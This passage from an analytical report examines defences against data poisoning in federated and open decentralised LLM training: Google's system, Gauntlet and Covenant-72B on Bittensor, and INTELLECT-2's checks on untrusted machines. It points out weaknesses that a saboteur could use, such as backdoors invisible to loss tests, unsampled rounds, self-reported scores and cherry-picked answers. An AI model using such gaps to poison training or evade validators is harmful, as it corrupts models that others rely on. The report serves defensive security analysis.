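The change also removes much of the conflict between privacy and defence. A program inside the protected hardware can read each phone's data, so it could clip or compare individual contributions, which secure aggregation prevents. People still can't read the data, so nobody could examine suspicious text by hand. The decryption keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, and investigators could not re-examine the uploads after that. The protection also depends on the hardware, which has known weaknesses.

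In the new system, phones that are available more often no longer have more influence. For the Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally. If 0.1% of devices were malicious, the upper limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning, about 17,800 of these uploads would be malicious.

Google tests new models on some of its users before a full release. In one test, with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model from the new system matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. A test like this could reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it would probably miss a backdoor that affected only one rare phrase, because so few people would type it.

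None of these papers from Google and Apple gives figures for attempted poisoning. This omission is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since a company may not detect an attack and has little reason to publicise one.

### How Gauntlet scores strangers' work

Gauntlet, a scoring system for open training runs, scores each participant's update by whether it improves the model, since these runs can't rely on phone manufacturers to vouch for participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital currency (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025). A computer called a validator determines who gets paid and whose updates are used.

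1. Every participant trains a copy of the model and publishes its update within a short time window.
2. The validator runs quick checks on many of the participants. The update must be on time and in the right format, and the participant's copy of the model must be no more than about three training steps away from the validator's.
3. The validator picks a few participants at random, five per round in this run, and tests their updates one at a time. It measures how much each update lowers the model's loss on a random sample of text.
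4. These measurements vary a lot between rounds, so the validator uses them only to rank the participants it has just tested. It then adjusts each one's long-term rating, using a method designed for multiplayer games.
5. Each participant also has its own assigned text. The validator checks whether the update lowers the loss more on this text than on random text, as it should if the participant trained on it. Someone who had copied another participant's update would show no such difference on average.
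6. The validator combines the results into a score. The 15 participants with the highest scores get equal weight in the combined update, and the rest get none.

The score is

score = μ × rating

where μ is a running average of the tests on assigned text, each of which counts as +1 or −1. Every failed quick check multiplies μ by 0.75. Suppose a participant has a rating of 30 and a μ of 0.8, for a score of 24. Four failed checks in a row would reduce μ to about 0.25 and the score to about 7.6, which would probably drop the participant from the top 15.

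Payments are proportional to the square of how far a participant's score is above the lowest in the group, so a participant twice as far above it earns four times as much. This encourages people to register one strong participant instead of splitting their hardware among many weak ones.

The validator runs its loss test on only a few updates each round, so a participant with a good record could send a harmful update before its score fell. With 25 active participants, each would avoid the test in 80% of rounds. Lidin and colleagues give the example of an enormous update that ruins the model the first time it is combined with the others. To prevent this, the system first scales all updates to the same size. They report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious participants, but give no figures. They also acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour.

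A backdoor would be particularly hard to catch because Gauntlet's validator measures loss on ordinary text, which a backdoor barely changes. An attacker could train properly on the assigned text and add some poisoned documents. Gauntlet does not forbid extra data, and it rewards participants who process more data. In simulations, Lidin and colleagues tested a participant who used twice as much data and one who had fallen three steps behind, but neither was trying to harm the model.

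Participants also have to trust the validator. Several validators help set the payments, but the one with the largest deposit supplies the list of accepted participants and the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from.

### Covenant-72B

The largest test of Gauntlet so far was the training of a 72-billion-parameter model, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*. Participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens and could join without approval. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, an expense that would have kept out most casual attackers. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and at most 20 updates counted in any round.

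The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in an ordinary data centre on almost twice as much text. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares the model to a standard language model from 2023 or 2024. Whatever the participants did didn't seriously damage the model's general abilities.

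On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had their updates accepted. The organisers kept spare participants available to quickly replace anyone who dropped out, and Gauntlet rejected updates that failed its checks, seemed to be of low quality or looked like copies. The published averages do not separate these causes, so the nearly one-third of submissions that were not accepted cannot all be assumed to be malicious. However, about three of the 20 places went unfilled on average, so it is likely that the checks rejected some updates and that participants were scarce at times.

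Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the company's own training run, mostly describes faults rather than attacks. The main difficulties were a validator that ran out of memory and participants who submitted late or fell out of step with the shared model. The company changed the reward system to reduce the second problem.

A successful run is weak evidence that a system can withstand skilled attackers, because there may not have been any. If one in every 100 people willing to join such a run were a saboteur, a run with 70 participants would still have about a 49% chance of attracting none. Standard benchmarks also would not reveal a backdoor.

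An open training run leaves more evidence than Google's or Apple's systems do. Participants upload their updates to online storage that the others can read, and each upload has a reliable timestamp. If the files survive, investigators could test them for the source of a backdoor. Finding the person responsible would be harder, because an identity on the blockchain can change owners.

### Cheating for money

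Paid participants have a motive to exploit the payment rules, and some evidence suggests that they do. In an earlier Bittensor project, each participant trained a whole model and the winner took the entire reward. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), this encouraged people to hoard their models instead of sharing them. Participants in Crusades, a later competition run by Covenant AI, "broke" the first version within a day, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*. They were after rewards, but their speed suggests that a scoring system will face people who search for its weaknesses.

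Most experiments on malicious participants assume that the people running the system are honest, which may be a poor assumption for a network that a few insiders can control. Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder accused one of Bittensor's co-founders of asserting control over the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*.

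### INTELLECT-2

Another way to use untrusted machines is to have them generate training data without accepting model updates from them. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Untrusted machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted cluster used the answers to train the model by reinforcement learning. The untrusted machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted cluster.

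Trusted validators checked a random sample of the answers for several kinds of cheating:

- **A different model.** Each machine supplied a TOPLOC record of its calculations, which the validators compared with their own. This took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to write the answer.
- **Answers cut short.** A machine could save work by stopping early. Each answer therefore had to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
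- **A cheaper model in disguise.** A machine could write the answer with a small model and use the large one only to produce the record. The answer would then contain many words that the large model considered unlikely.
- **Easy questions.** A formula based on the machine's address and the training step determined which questions it had to answer.
- **Invalid files.** Scores had to fall within a permitted range, and the trainer had to be able to read the file.

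If a file failed, the system discarded it, penalised the machine that had sent it and removed that machine from the run.

These checks are suited to catching people who want to be paid for less work, but a saboteur might get past them. For example, the machines reported their own scores, so one could report a score of 1 for a wrong answer and stay within the permitted range. The published list of checks does not mention regrading the answers. A machine could also generate several genuine answers to its assigned question and submit only the one that best served the attack.

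The training included a length penalty that would have weakened the attack in which Blagoev and colleagues taught models to write needlessly long answers. Jaghouar and colleagues wanted users to be able to set how long the model reasons, so they gave each question a target length and deducted 0.0003 points for every token above or below it. A correct answer earned one point, and an answer 1,000 tokens too long lost 0.3 points.

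Jaghouar and colleagues' preparations also showed how easily training can fail without an attacker. In early experiments, larger models became unstable and sometimes collapsed. The team traced much of the problem to a formula that allowed very large updates, and another collapse to a tool for speeding up the calculations. An operator whose training run fails has good reason to suspect a bug first, so a saboteur who caused only occasional failures could go unnoticed for a long time.
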